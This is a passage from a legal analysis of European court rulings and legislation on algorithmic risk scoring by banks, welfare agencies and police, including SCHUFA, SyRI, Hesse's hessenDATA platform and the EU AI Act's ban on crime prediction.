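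*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* argues that the Court overlooked weaknesses in the data and the reviewers. Passengers supply their own details and airlines have little reason to check them, so the records contain mistakes, gaps and even invented names and passport numbers. The system has also produced few confirmed cases to learn from, so units may have to base their criteria on officers' experience, including their prejudices. Reviewers may trust the software too much, or follow it selectively when it confirms what they already believe. Experiments with bail and hiring decisions, described earlier, support both concerns.

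The false-hit figures are some evidence against the simpler worry, automation bias, because officials who reject at least five in six hits are not approving whatever the software produces. But the figures are based only on the officials' own verdicts, so they do not show whether the remaining passengers deserved suspicion, or how many real suspects the officials dismissed. An official who rejects 997 of every 1,000 hits could easily start rejecting the other three out of habit.

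Selective review is the more serious problem, because a high rejection rate can hide it. Suppose officials reject 90% of the false hits on passengers with German names and 80% of those on passengers with Arabic names. An innocent passenger with an Arabic name who triggers a hit is then twice as likely to be referred to the police. The records that the Court requires could reveal this, but only if someone analyses them by group.

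### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Passenger information units reject most of their software's results, whereas German banks, according to the court that heard the case, almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's credit score is too low. Many of those scores come from SCHUFA, a private company that estimates whether someone will repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its customers made the decisions.

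This left OQ with nobody who could explain the refusal. The bank had made the decision but did not know how the score worked, while SCHUFA knew but claimed it had made no decision. The CJEU addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, by treating the production of a score as itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Software had produced OQ's score, and the score affected OQ significantly because a low one nearly always led to a refusal.

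A score of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. If a state passes a law to permit such scoring, the law must contain safeguards, including sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors and prevent discriminatory effects, and a right to human intervention.

The Court took its account of how banks use the scores from the German court that referred the case, according to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog. The next claimant will therefore need evidence of what recipients do with a bad score.

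### What this would mean for police, probation and bail scores

Article 22 of the GDPR does not bind police forces and probation services when they deal with crime. There is still a good case for applying the SCHUFA ruling to them, because Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses nearly the same words, and an authority could avoid it just as easily by calling a score preparatory. The outcome is uncertain, though, because part of the Court's reasoning depended on the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision, which the Directive's article on access does not include. SCHUFA also concerned two separate organisations, whereas a police force that scores people and then acts on the scores cannot claim that someone else decided.

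If the ruling does apply, it would probably have the least effect on bail, at least where judges depart from the recommendation as often as judges in Utah and Dane County did.

A probation score is more likely to count as an automated decision. Suppose the probation officer with sixty files, in the invented example from the first section, puts 97 of every 100 people labelled "high" on weekly reporting. The score would then count as the decision, even though an officer signed every case, and the service would need a law that authorised the scoring and provided safeguards. The service might reply that its officers would have made the same choices without the score, as Dane County's commissioners mostly did. It is unclear whether the CJEU would accept this, because in SCHUFA the Court considered how often a low score led to a refusal, not what the bank would have done without the score.

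The ruling could give people on police lists an identifiable decision to challenge, which the rules on automated decisions otherwise lack. In Pasco County, deputies had to visit everyone on the list. If analysts there had just taken the 100 highest scores, a European court could have treated the scoring as the decision and the repeated visits as evidence of its effect. Analysts who had seriously reviewed each file could have argued that they did not draw strongly on the score.

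The SCHUFA test resembles the Wisconsin Supreme Court's rule in *Loomis* that COMPAS may not be the determinative factor in certain sentencing decisions. To check this, a Wisconsin appeal court looks at the other reasons the judge gave, but under SCHUFA, good written reasons would not help much if a high score led to the same result in nearly every case.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

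Someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

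An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the agency had told the truth. The CJEU instead required the agency to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not sufficient, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

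That kind of explanation would work well for the invented probation score. The 24-year-old man has 10 points, a 60% estimate and the label "high". Without the two points for his neighbourhood, he would have 8 points, a 45% estimate and the label "medium". Knowing this, he can argue that his address kept him from getting lighter supervision. He would still need figures on other people to show that the neighbourhood item disadvantages an ethnic group.

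A company that invokes trade secrecy to withhold information must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right of access. The Court held that national law may not decide this balance in advance, as an Austrian rule generally did in favour of secrecy. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the judges upheld a sentence without seeing how COMPAS weighed its factors. A court following the EU Court's approach could have examined the weights and then decided how much Loomis should learn.

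This ruling, too, rests on the GDPR, and the Law Enforcement Directive lets states restrict the right of access in order to protect investigations. *Ligue des droits humains* gives someone scored by the police a better starting point, because the Court derived the right to understand how the screening works from the right to a remedy.

### Police cases and reform since the rulings

The CJEU does not appear to have applied SCHUFA to police, probation or bail scores yet. Its closest recent judgment on police data, Comdribus, concerns fingerprints and photographs. On 19 March 2026 the Court ruled that plausible suspicion of an offence does not by itself justify collecting biometric data, and that the collection must be absolutely necessary, according to Agence Europe's *Existence of plausible suspicions of a criminal offence is not sufficient*. In EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European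 Union condemns France’s police profiling* (2026), the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net called for the practice to be urgently dismantled in French police databases. Comdribus shows that the Court is willing to enforce the Law Enforcement Directive strictly, but it does not settle when a score counts as a decision.

The European Commission has tried to change Article 22 of the GDPR, on which the credit rulings rest. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have rewritten the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The exceptions would have stayed much the same, but EDRi (2026) objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That prohibition was an important part of the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA. The proposal would also have let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision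 instead. Business supporters saw this as a useful clarification, while EDRi (2026) said it would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft sent to national delegations on 20 February, dropped the change, but the legislation was still pending in July, so the change could return. It would affect policing only indirectly, since the package amends the GDPR and does not amend Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. But a police force could more easily argue that SCHUFA should not apply to its scores if the GDPR's wording no longer matched that of Article 11.

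## Two laws struck down: Dutch welfare-fraud scoring and Hesse's police data platform

The Court of Justice upheld the airline screening law by reading limits into it. Two national courts that reviewed similar legislation went further. The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), refused to apply the Dutch law behind a system for finding benefit fraud. Three years later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the states of Hesse and Hamburg had given their police too much freedom to analyse data. Both courts examined what the legislation allowed, including uses that nobody had yet tried, rather than what the software had done to a particular person.

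### How SyRI picked people out

Under rules dating from 2014, Dutch municipalities, the tax and benefits authorities, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could use SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") to pool their files and look for fraud. The police could not start a SyRI project, but they and prosecutors could ask for the results.

The rules listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the list. One category covered whether someone had to take a civic integration course. Only immigrants have that obligation, so this information could serve as a proxy for foreign origin.

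A project began when two or more agencies asked the social affairs minister to run one. A government-appointed foundation replaced the names in their files with codes and compared the files with a risk model. Each warning sign, or indicator, earned points, with more for rarer ones. Anyone whose total reached a preset cut-off was a potential hit. The foundation then restored the names and passed the hits to analysts at the inspectorate, who removed the false ones and decided who deserved investigation. The minister sent the agencies a "risk report" on each person the analysts selected, and the report could stay on a register for two years.

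Parliament had seen only a few examples of indicators, such as a couple who claim benefits at separate addresses but live together, or a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles in a short time. An older Dutch project made a similar kind of inference, using water consumption in 65 municipalities to check whether welfare recipients lived where they said.

The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts. The claimants, a group of civil rights organisations joined by the trade union federation FNV, argued that this would confirm the districts' reputation regardless of how their residents behaved. Researchers feared the same feedback loop from PredPol, which directed police patrols rather than benefit checks.

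### Why secrecy sank the Dutch law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes striking a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. The Hague judges accepted most of the state's case, agreeing that fraud was a pressing problem, with an undisputed figure of €153 million for social security fraud alone, and that the government should use new technology against it. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls that concession somewhat disappointing, though it follows from the discretion the Convention gives national authorities.

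The court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The state had kept the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not establish what SyRI was. The claimants said it used deep learning, while the state said it was a simple decision tree. The court assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning, but noted that the legislation left room for it.

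Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. Given the amount of data and the number of sources, the court saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards neutralised that risk, because that depended on indicators they could not see. The state pointed to the analysts who removed false hits, but the court found this check insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret. People did not learn that SyRI had processed their data, or that a risk report named them, unless they asked or an investigation followed.

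The court also objected that each agency judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and that nobody independent assessed the combined files before a project began. The national committee that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The claimants won without having to prove that SyRI discriminated, and the judges did not find that it had. The legislation failed because it gave no one the means to check. The judgment does not require governments to publish every indicator. The state worried that people would game the system, which is a reason to keep a model from the public but does not justify keeping it from a judge. The judges objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate", so a law that gave an independent auditor full access might have survived.

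The court only partly addressed human control. It held that a risk report significantly affects the person named, even if no investigation follows, but left open whether the report was a prohibited automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a claimant would have a stronger argument that it was, if there was evidence that agencies nearly always acted on the reports.

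The judges refused to order the state to disclose the models or destroy the data, and the general power to share files remained in force. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

### The childcare benefits scandal

While the SyRI case was in court, another Dutch scoring system was causing far more harm. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2018 it still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years before.

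The regulator called this processing unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which the tax authority could check without treating people differently by nationality. In terms of the European justification test, the indicator failed the necessity step. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The blacklist had covered about 270,000 people, many of them without good grounds.

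A human reviewed the high-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers received no information about why the model had selected an application. They could look for mistakes, which long benefits files often contain, but they could not tell when an applicant's nationality had led the model to select the file.

Officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, and families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

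That number does not measure the model's errors. Officials demanded all-or-nothing repayments because of how they read the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Many families also came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency. Officials used the score to help choose whom to examine, and the repayment rule made an examination ruinous. A fair model would have spread the same harsh treatment more evenly, so the scandal is stronger evidence about discrimination than about how much damage scoring does by itself.

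Parliament nevertheless passed a new law on pooling data, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect in 2025. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", after the benefit-fraud detection system that had been struck down, and the data protection authority had advised the Senate to reject it. The act covers named partnerships, including some that fight organised crime and trace unexplained wealth, and gives police and prosecutors who belong to them a firmer legal basis for joint analysis in law enforcement.

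### Hesse's platform and the case for it

Bäuerle (2026) reports in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, a data analysis program from the American company Palantir. The state adapted it as hessenDATA, which connects police databases that officers previously had to search one by one. An officer who starts with a name can see links to people, places, objects and earlier cases. Unlike SyRI, which scored whole districts to find suspects, hessenDATA responds to searches that officers begin.

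Investigators of terrorism and organised crime collect large amounts of data in many formats. In defence of the police platforms, the two state governments told the Constitutional Court that an ordinary search would rarely find the important connections, especially when time was short. Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (2026), a submission by the detectives' professional association, also defends such platforms, arguing that offenders now divide their work, cooperate closely and often operate across borders. Dirk Peglow, the association's chairman, complained after the ruling that officers without them were working as they had 20 years earlier.

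The court largely accepted this. Its summary of the judgment of 16 February 2023, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023), describes the analysis as suitable for preventing serious crime, and as necessary because no milder method would work as well. The laws failed at the final step, proportionality.

### Why linking old data is a new intrusion

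In German constitutional law, the principle of purpose limitation partly explains why Hesse's police could intrude further on people's rights by searching data they already held more efficiently. Police may generally reuse data for the task for which they collected it. To use it for another purpose, they must meet roughly the same conditions as for collecting it again for that purpose.

The court held that this was not enough, because analysis can produce information that no single file contains. Suppose a woman reports a stolen bicycle and witnesses a car accident, and her number is in the phone of a man police later arrest for drug dealing. Each record is harmless alone, but a platform that links them might show that the accident happened outside the dealer's flat and that the stolen bicycle turned up at the home of one of his customers. She would look like part of his circle, though she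 has done nothing wrong and the police have collected nothing new about her.

Such results can come close to a full profile of a person. The court therefore treated automated analysis as a separate interference with informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide how others use one's personal data. According to the headnotes to the judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the interference affects everyone whose data the software processes. That includes victims, witnesses and bystanders who never appear in the results.

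How serious the interference is depends on several factors:

- the type and amount of data, including how much concerns people whom the police do not suspect;
- the method, since a search for matches reveals less than an open-ended search for statistical anomalies;
- the likelihood of errors and discrimination;
- how hard it is to retrace the links that the software makes.

Self-learning software makes the last two worse, but the German court did not forbid it. Months earlier, the EU Court had barred airline screening from using self-learning systems that change their own criteria. On discrimination, as Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil rights group that brought the case, notes in a later submission, the German court added that the risks are less acceptable the closer the effects come to the unequal treatment the constitution prohibits. The court found no evidence of actual discrimination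 in Hesse and did not need any, since it was ruling on the powers themselves.

Those powers were almost unlimited. Neither state's law restricted the data or the methods, and both would have allowed the police to predict how dangerous a particular person was. The police did not have the technology to do this at the time, but the court considered that irrelevant because a law must be proportionate in every use it permits, including those the police cannot yet carry out.

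### How much danger the police must show

The more intrusive the analysis, the stronger the grounds the police need. The table sets out the court's scale.

| What the law allows | What it may protect | Grounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide data and open methods | Life, limb, liberty and similarly weighty interests | Identifiable danger |
| Less intrusive analysis | Interests of at least considerable weight | Identifiable danger |
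| Less intrusive analysis | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly less than an identifiable danger |
| Analysis that reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or that only finds dangerous places | The purpose for which police hold the data | Purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger lies between a general suspicion and an imminent threat. It requires facts that point to a certain kind of harm in the foreseeable future and to the people likely to be involved, although the details may still be open. A hunch that a district attracts burglars would not be enough. The last row of the table is favorable to place-based prediction systems such as PRECOBS.

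Hesse and Hamburg had allowed police to analyse data to prevent any of a long list of serious offences, after a "case-by-case assessment" that the laws did not define. Some of these offences consisted only of preparing for a crime. At the hearing, the Hessian police said that in practice they always started from an actual or suspected offence and then judged whether similar offences were likely. The court found that insufficient because even this practice did not require an identifiable danger.

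If lawmakers want the police to act on weaker grounds, the law itself must restrict the data and methods the police use. Lawmakers may leave some details to regulations or to the police, but then the law must require the police to document and publish the rules they adopt. This requirement addresses the problem that led a Dutch court to strike down the SyRI law, because courts can examine published rules.

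The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police had never used. It allowed Hesse's to remain in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Under the interim conditions, officers had to suspect a particularly serious crime that had already happened and expect similar ones that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing, and could not use data from phone surveillance, undercover officers or similarly intrusive methods. The ruling covered only the power to prevent crimes, because the complaint against a second power, to avert existing dangers, was inadmissible.

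### The rewritten Hessian law

Hesse amended its law in 2023 and relaxed it in December 2024, when it lifted restrictions on the use of AI. According to *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), written for a hacker association that opposes the platform, the law now names the kinds of data officers may analyse, but the list covers most of what the police hold. It includes case files, police information systems, phone records, the contents of seized devices and data from other forces, and excludes only data from bugged homes and secret remote searches of computers. The law again allows analysis of phone records, which the interim conditions had excluded. The court had said that those conditions did not bind the legislature, so allowing phone records again does not by itself make the new law unconstitutional.

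The new law also lets many officers see a little of the data and a few see more, and it allows more complex analysis when the occasion is more serious. This follows the court's idea of a sliding scale, but Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte objects in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that the legislature left the essential rules to the police. The group filed a new constitutional complaint in June 2024.

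Kurz and colleagues cite press research that about 2,000 officers use the platform 15,000 times a year, or 60 times every working day. They infer that it has become an everyday tool rather than one reserved for serious cases. This is plausible but not conclusive, since one murder investigation could account for dozens of searches. Their more damaging finding is that after the 2023 ruling, the police reportedly restricted what officers could see but kept feeding the same data into the system. If the processing itself interferes with the rights of everyone in the database, hiding some of the results does not remove that interference. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that permanently pooling the data is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs a search, and that the new laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage limits or thresholds for it.

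Hesse requires methods that are reliable and largely free of discriminatory results. SyRI's legislation had no such legal standard, but Kurz and colleagues point out that no binding procedure tests whether Hesse's software still meets it after an update. An outside review would also be difficult. Bavaria paid the Fraunhofer research institute €430,000 to examine the state's own Palantir software in 2023, and the review could not estimate how often the program produced false hits. Some of the data are also highly sensitive. Hessian psychiatric hospitals must tell the police before releasing certain patients held as a danger to others, and Kurz and colleagues warn that these reports can enter the analysis.

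The state's best answer is that officers stay in charge because they begin each search, read the results and decide what to do. Hamburg tried to guarantee this in 2019 by choosing the word "interpretation" instead of "analysis", meaning that the software would find matches and the police would evaluate them. The court replied that the law had to say so clearly. Even then, an officer can judge a link only by seeing how the software made it. Hesse logs who uses the platform but, according to Kurz and colleagues, not the processing inside it, so neither the officer nor a judge could later reconstruct why a bystander's name appeared. Officers could still check many links by hand against the underlying records, and a duty to do so before acting on a result would strengthen the state's argument.

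### More platforms, more complaints

The ruling did not slow the spread of these systems. Bäuerle describes a wave of new state and federal laws since 2023. He also notes that in almost three dozen earlier cases on security agencies' data, the court had likewise rejected the details but left the instrument itself available. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers make so little use of the limits the court described, especially the choice of data.

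North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria also use Gotham. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's law in 2022. The state rewrote it extensively in late 2025, and the Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint in February 2026, so the police there may keep using the software. According to the same group, Bavaria's police used their version, VeRA, for at least a year without any legal basis. The group filed a complaint against Bavaria's new law in July 2025. That complaint and the second Hessian one were still pending in September 2026. The rulings on them will probably decide how much detail a law must contain.

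Other German states have drafted similar laws. Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) is a draft law for a platform that would connect the state's police data. In Saxony-Anhalt, experts opposed a similar bill before the state parliament voted on it, according to the netzpolitik.org news page *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*.

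The federal government wants the same powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In May it introduced a bill on digital police powers, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), and a companion bill on terrorism. Another bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would add cross-case data analysis to the code of criminal procedure, extending its use from preventing crimes to solving them. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) called the drafts on police powers largely unconstitutional. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the bills leave discrimination, human control and legal remedies unresolved. In October 2026, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the federal powers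 as planned.

Part of the German debate concerns the supplier, Palantir. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argues that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, calls for open systems that independent bodies can check and that are subject only to European law. Replacing Palantir would not fix a law that allows too much, because the Constitutional Court's objections would also apply to a German product. But it could make the software easier to inspect, which matters for both legal tests. It would also help with the EU AI Act, because Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, expects such tools usually to count as high-risk under the Act.

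## The EU AI Act's partial ban on crime prediction

Police may keep using a data platform that counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, under certain conditions. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also bans a short list of practices outright, including some crime prediction under Article 5(1)(d). Whether the ban covers a risk score depends mainly on the information used to produce it, and not on the score's accuracy or the size of the gap it produces between ethnic groups.

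### What Article 5(1)(d) prohibits

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The fullest account of its meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind anyone, and the EU Court of Justice may read the Act differently. They set out three conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it;
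- the system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence;
- the assessment rests solely on profiling the person, on assessing his or her personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

The ban applies to developers and police forces, but only if the tool is AI. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A points table that officials wrote by hand, like Pasco County's, would probably not qualify. In *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a study of police software in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Ferris and Lyall (2025) write that most of the systems European authorities use rely on classic statistics rather than AI. A court might disagree about some of them, since a model whose weights a computer calculated from past cases arguably does infer how to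 generate its predictions.

To fall under the ban, a system must also make predictions about people and crimes. Software that ranks districts for patrols is therefore not banned, unless it feeds a district's score into the profile of someone who lives there. Tax and customs authorities may score companies for fraud but not sole traders, because scoring a sole trader means profiling a person. The ban applies to banks when the law requires them to look for money launderers, but not to businesses that check their customers only to protect themselves.

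The ban also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations or irregularities in tax returns. A government cannot escape the ban just by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. Courts look at how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty is. These criteria could decide whether the ban covers a successor to the Dutch fraud system SyRI, since benefit fraud can lead to either an administrative fine or a prosecution.

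### What "solely" means here

In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" concerns the information behind the risk assessment, whereas in data protection law it concerns whether a person took part in the decision. A prediction may therefore rest solely on a profile even if an officer's review gives the decision meaningful human involvement.

According to the Act's preamble, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. It lists nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of personal characteristics. The Commission accepts that a prediction may escape the ban if it also uses other factors, but these must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so adding a token variable is not enough. The clearest examples of such factors are facts that the authorities have already established and can verify.

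The guidelines give three examples of systems that the ban would probably cover:

- a police force predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status;
- a tax authority searches everyone's returns for possible tax crimes, using dual nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferred variables;
- a police department scores children partly on the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends, then registers them and sends inspectors.

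The tax example resembles the Dutch childcare benefit model, which used nationality to score applicants. The police department in the last example has much the same aim as Amsterdam did with ProKid+.

It is less clear how the ban applies to criminal records. A conviction is a verifiable fact about what someone did, but using software to turn convictions into a probability is still profiling under data protection law. The Commission treats a prisoner's past offences as objective facts when a human assesses the prisoner for early release. Its examples don't settle whether the ban covers a list like Chicago's, which scored people on arrests that might never have led to a charge.

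### The exception for human assessments

The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they have joined dark web chats about buying weapons. The police may use AI that combines location-based crime forecasts with records of the suspects' cars.

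The Commission also applies the exception when a judge deciding on pre-trial detention uses an AI tool trained on criminal histories, age groups, social behaviour, income and employment. This is a generous reading, because "involvement in a criminal activity" most naturally refers to a crime that someone has committed or is preparing, but a bail judge also has to predict what the defendant will do if released. On this reading, an AI version of COMPAS could remain lawful at bail hearings, though the Court of Justice may take a narrower view.

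### Three invented systems

The table applies the rule to three invented systems. All of them use machine learning, so there is no doubt that they are AI.

| System | What it predicts | Information behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth list | Which residents aged 16 to 24 will commit a robbery within a year | Age, address, school absences, family benefits, siblings' arrests | Banned |
| Parole model | Whether a prisoner will reoffend | Age and job prospects, supporting an officer's assessment of documented offences and conduct in prison | High-risk |
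| Burglary map | Which squares of a city will have burglaries tomorrow | Dates and places of reported burglaries | Neither |

The parole model is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of offending or reoffending (point 6(d)). Point 6 also covers tools that assess the risk of becoming a victim of crime. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that a system that does not meet all the ban's conditions will be high-risk instead. That is too broad, because point 6 does not cover the burglary map, which does not assess people.

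Human review can take the youth list out of the ban only if the reviewer adds facts beyond the profiles. If an officer approves the top 50 names every Monday, the list is still based on profiles and the ban still applies. If the officer instead reads the files, visits the schools and strikes out 15 names, that is real human control. But the other 35 young people are still listed because of their address and their siblings, so the ban probably still applies.

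Now suppose that detectives investigating a robbery have a witness and phone records that place six young men at the scene. They use the same software and data to help decide which of the six to investigate first. Their assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime, so this use would be high-risk but lawful, provided the police also meet the Act's other requirements.

The exception applies only if the facts come before the prediction. Ferris and Lyall argue that it makes the ban meaningless, since police can always claim that AI merely supports their own judgement. This goes too far as a reading of the text, which also requires the facts, but it is more convincing as a forecast of what police will do. An officer who gets a name from the software can usually find something in the file afterwards to support the suspicion, and the force itself holds the records showing which came first.

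### What high-risk status demands

The Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, usually the developer, and on the deployer, the police force or other body that uses the system. Article 10 requires a provider that trains a model to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also check the data for bias, especially where the system's outputs could influence its future inputs.

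Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. For crime prediction, the Commission adds that reviewers should ensure that any prediction rests on verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. It cites the EU Court of Justice's ruling on airline passenger data as a guide to what human assessment involves.

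These rules resemble the ICO's draft guidance in Britain and share its main weakness. They ensure that a reviewer can override the system, but Dane County's bail trial showed that a score may not improve decisions even when reviewers override it freely.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. This is similar to the British equality duty, since it obliges an authority to consider discrimination before anyone has been harmed. Writing an assessment is not enough, as the Bridges case against South Wales Police showed. Developers of crime scores check their own compliance, because among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems may need certification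 by an outside body.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Checking a score for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, but data protection law restricts its use. The Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to extend the exception to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk. This law is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

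The new Article 4a allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion or health if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. They must restrict access to the data, record their reasons for processing them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

A probation service can therefore no longer argue that data protection law stops it from checking its risk score for bias. But the exception does not require deployers to check, although Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. The rule against sharing the data may also keep it from independent researchers, who produced most of the evidence on racial disparities in COMPAS.

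### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply to police and court systems from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
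|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban in Article 5(1)(d), for old and new systems alike |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new systems listed in Annex III, and for older ones whose design changes significantly |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act's rules for AI in the EU's own large databases, such as those for borders and visas |

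The date for the EU databases appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

A system counts as old if anyone in the EU lawfully used or sold the same type and model before December 2027. If the design stayed the same, a police force could therefore buy a program in 2029 that another force had first used in 2027 and apparently not have to comply until August 2030. Until then, the main limits on the program would be the ban, the Law Enforcement Directive, and national police and equality law.

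### National security and the closed register

The Act does not cover AI that authorities use exclusively for national security. A tool that predicts terrorism from nationality and address could therefore be unlawful for a police force but lawful for an intelligence service. A system sold for both law enforcement and national security must comply with the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission's guidelines do not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins. This matters most in counter-terrorism, where the same officers may do both.

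The EU is also setting up a public database of high-risk systems, but police and migration authorities register theirs in a section closed to the public. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* calls the result a "silicon curtain" of secrecy. Police may have reason to keep a model's details secret, but it is harder to justify hiding the fact that a force uses one at all. The British government, by contrast, has promised a public registry of police AI.

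Regulators can see the closed entries. Equality bodies and data protection authorities can also obtain documents about a system, but the Omnibus requires requests made under the Act to go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. These bodies keep any existing power to request documents directly from a police force.

Statewatch also objects that providers may classify a system on the high-risk list as not high-risk. Providers cannot do this for most person-based crime scores, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

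### Gaps between the Act and the Directive

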